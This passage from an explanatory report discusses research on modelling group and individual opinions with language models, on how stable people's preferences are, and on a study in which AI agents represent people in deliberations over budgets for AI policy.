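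The inferred answers worked about as well as real ones when used as examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on questions about national opinion was 71.7 percent with inferred answers and 71.2 percent with true survey answers. On US political opinion, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the inferred answers so that they were equally accurate individually but fit together less well, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points.

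This suggests that ordinary chat training leaves much of a model's knowledge about groups intact but hard to reach. The method doesn't recover individual opinions, though, because the "correct" answer for each country or party was its most common one. Even a perfect score would leave out everyone who disagreed. Choosing the answers that fit together best could also make a group's opinions look more uniform and stereotypical than they are.

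The gains were also uneven. Turkey and Jordan benefited a lot, but Nigeria, Russia and US independents showed no significant improvement over simply naming the group, and Brazil's accuracy fell. Mahbub and colleagues found that for groups like these, it helps to ask people the questions the model is least certain about.

### How much individuality is noise?

Ahn and colleagues estimated how much of what averaging removes is day-to-day variation in people's answers, since a skeptic could argue that much of it is and so isn't worth keeping. They used a survey that asked about 2,000 people some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and calculated how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. About 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable, and the other 39 percent was noise that changed between the two occasions.

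Almost all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, not a general tendency to give high or low answers. Given a detailed description of a person, a model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's individual predictions. Training on human answers made the spread of one model's predictions more realistic, but two models trained this way became worse at predicting how particular people differed from the average.

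People's preferences between chatbot responses may be less stable than their survey answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same response 74 percent of the time when they had originally found it much better, and in 17 of 29 cases (59 percent) when they had found it only slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the other 12 judgments may have changed to a tie, but a single slight preference is still weak evidence about what someone wants.

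Stereotypes are another source of false individuality. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can react strongly to a group label and exaggerate differences that members of the group don't show. The weak results for demographics in the value-profile experiments suggest that this risk is serious outside politics.

The skeptic is right about a large minority of the variation, and current models often do better by predicting the average. But most of the variation that Ahn and colleagues measured was real. Averaging loses it, and so do most attempts to guess it from a description. Asking people directly about the topic recovers far more. Accuracy is especially important when a good compromise exists. In the running example, personalizing stopped helping at an error rate of about 11 percent.

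### An agent for each person

When a decision applies to everyone, a model can't give each person a different result, but it can still represent each person separately while the decision is being made. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 people in the United States. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy, such as limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data.

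Each participant tried three procedures in random order, each on a different topic. In one, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for their views in a discussion with other agents. In the third, the participant joined the discussion with four agents playing other people.

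Average satisfaction was 6.1 out of 10 for the single AI, 6.9 for the personal agent and 7.6 for speaking directly, so the agent closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and speaking directly. It closed 68 percent of the gap on a separate satisfaction questionnaire and 82 percent on fairness.

Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap. They seem to have valued taking part for its own sake. One participant said they had "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". People also changed their own preferred budgets more when they spoke for themselves (15.4 percentage points) than when agents spoke for them (13.9). A profile recorded beforehand can therefore miss views that people would form during a discussion.

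Higher satisfaction doesn't show that the agents produced budgets closer to what people wanted. Some participants may have liked watching an agent argue for them. All the other people in the discussions were simulated, so the study didn't test whether real opponents would accept the result.

In 5,947 further discussions that used only simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to each person's preferred one. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped, and agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other models. Two people with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because of how they instructed their agents or which model represented them.
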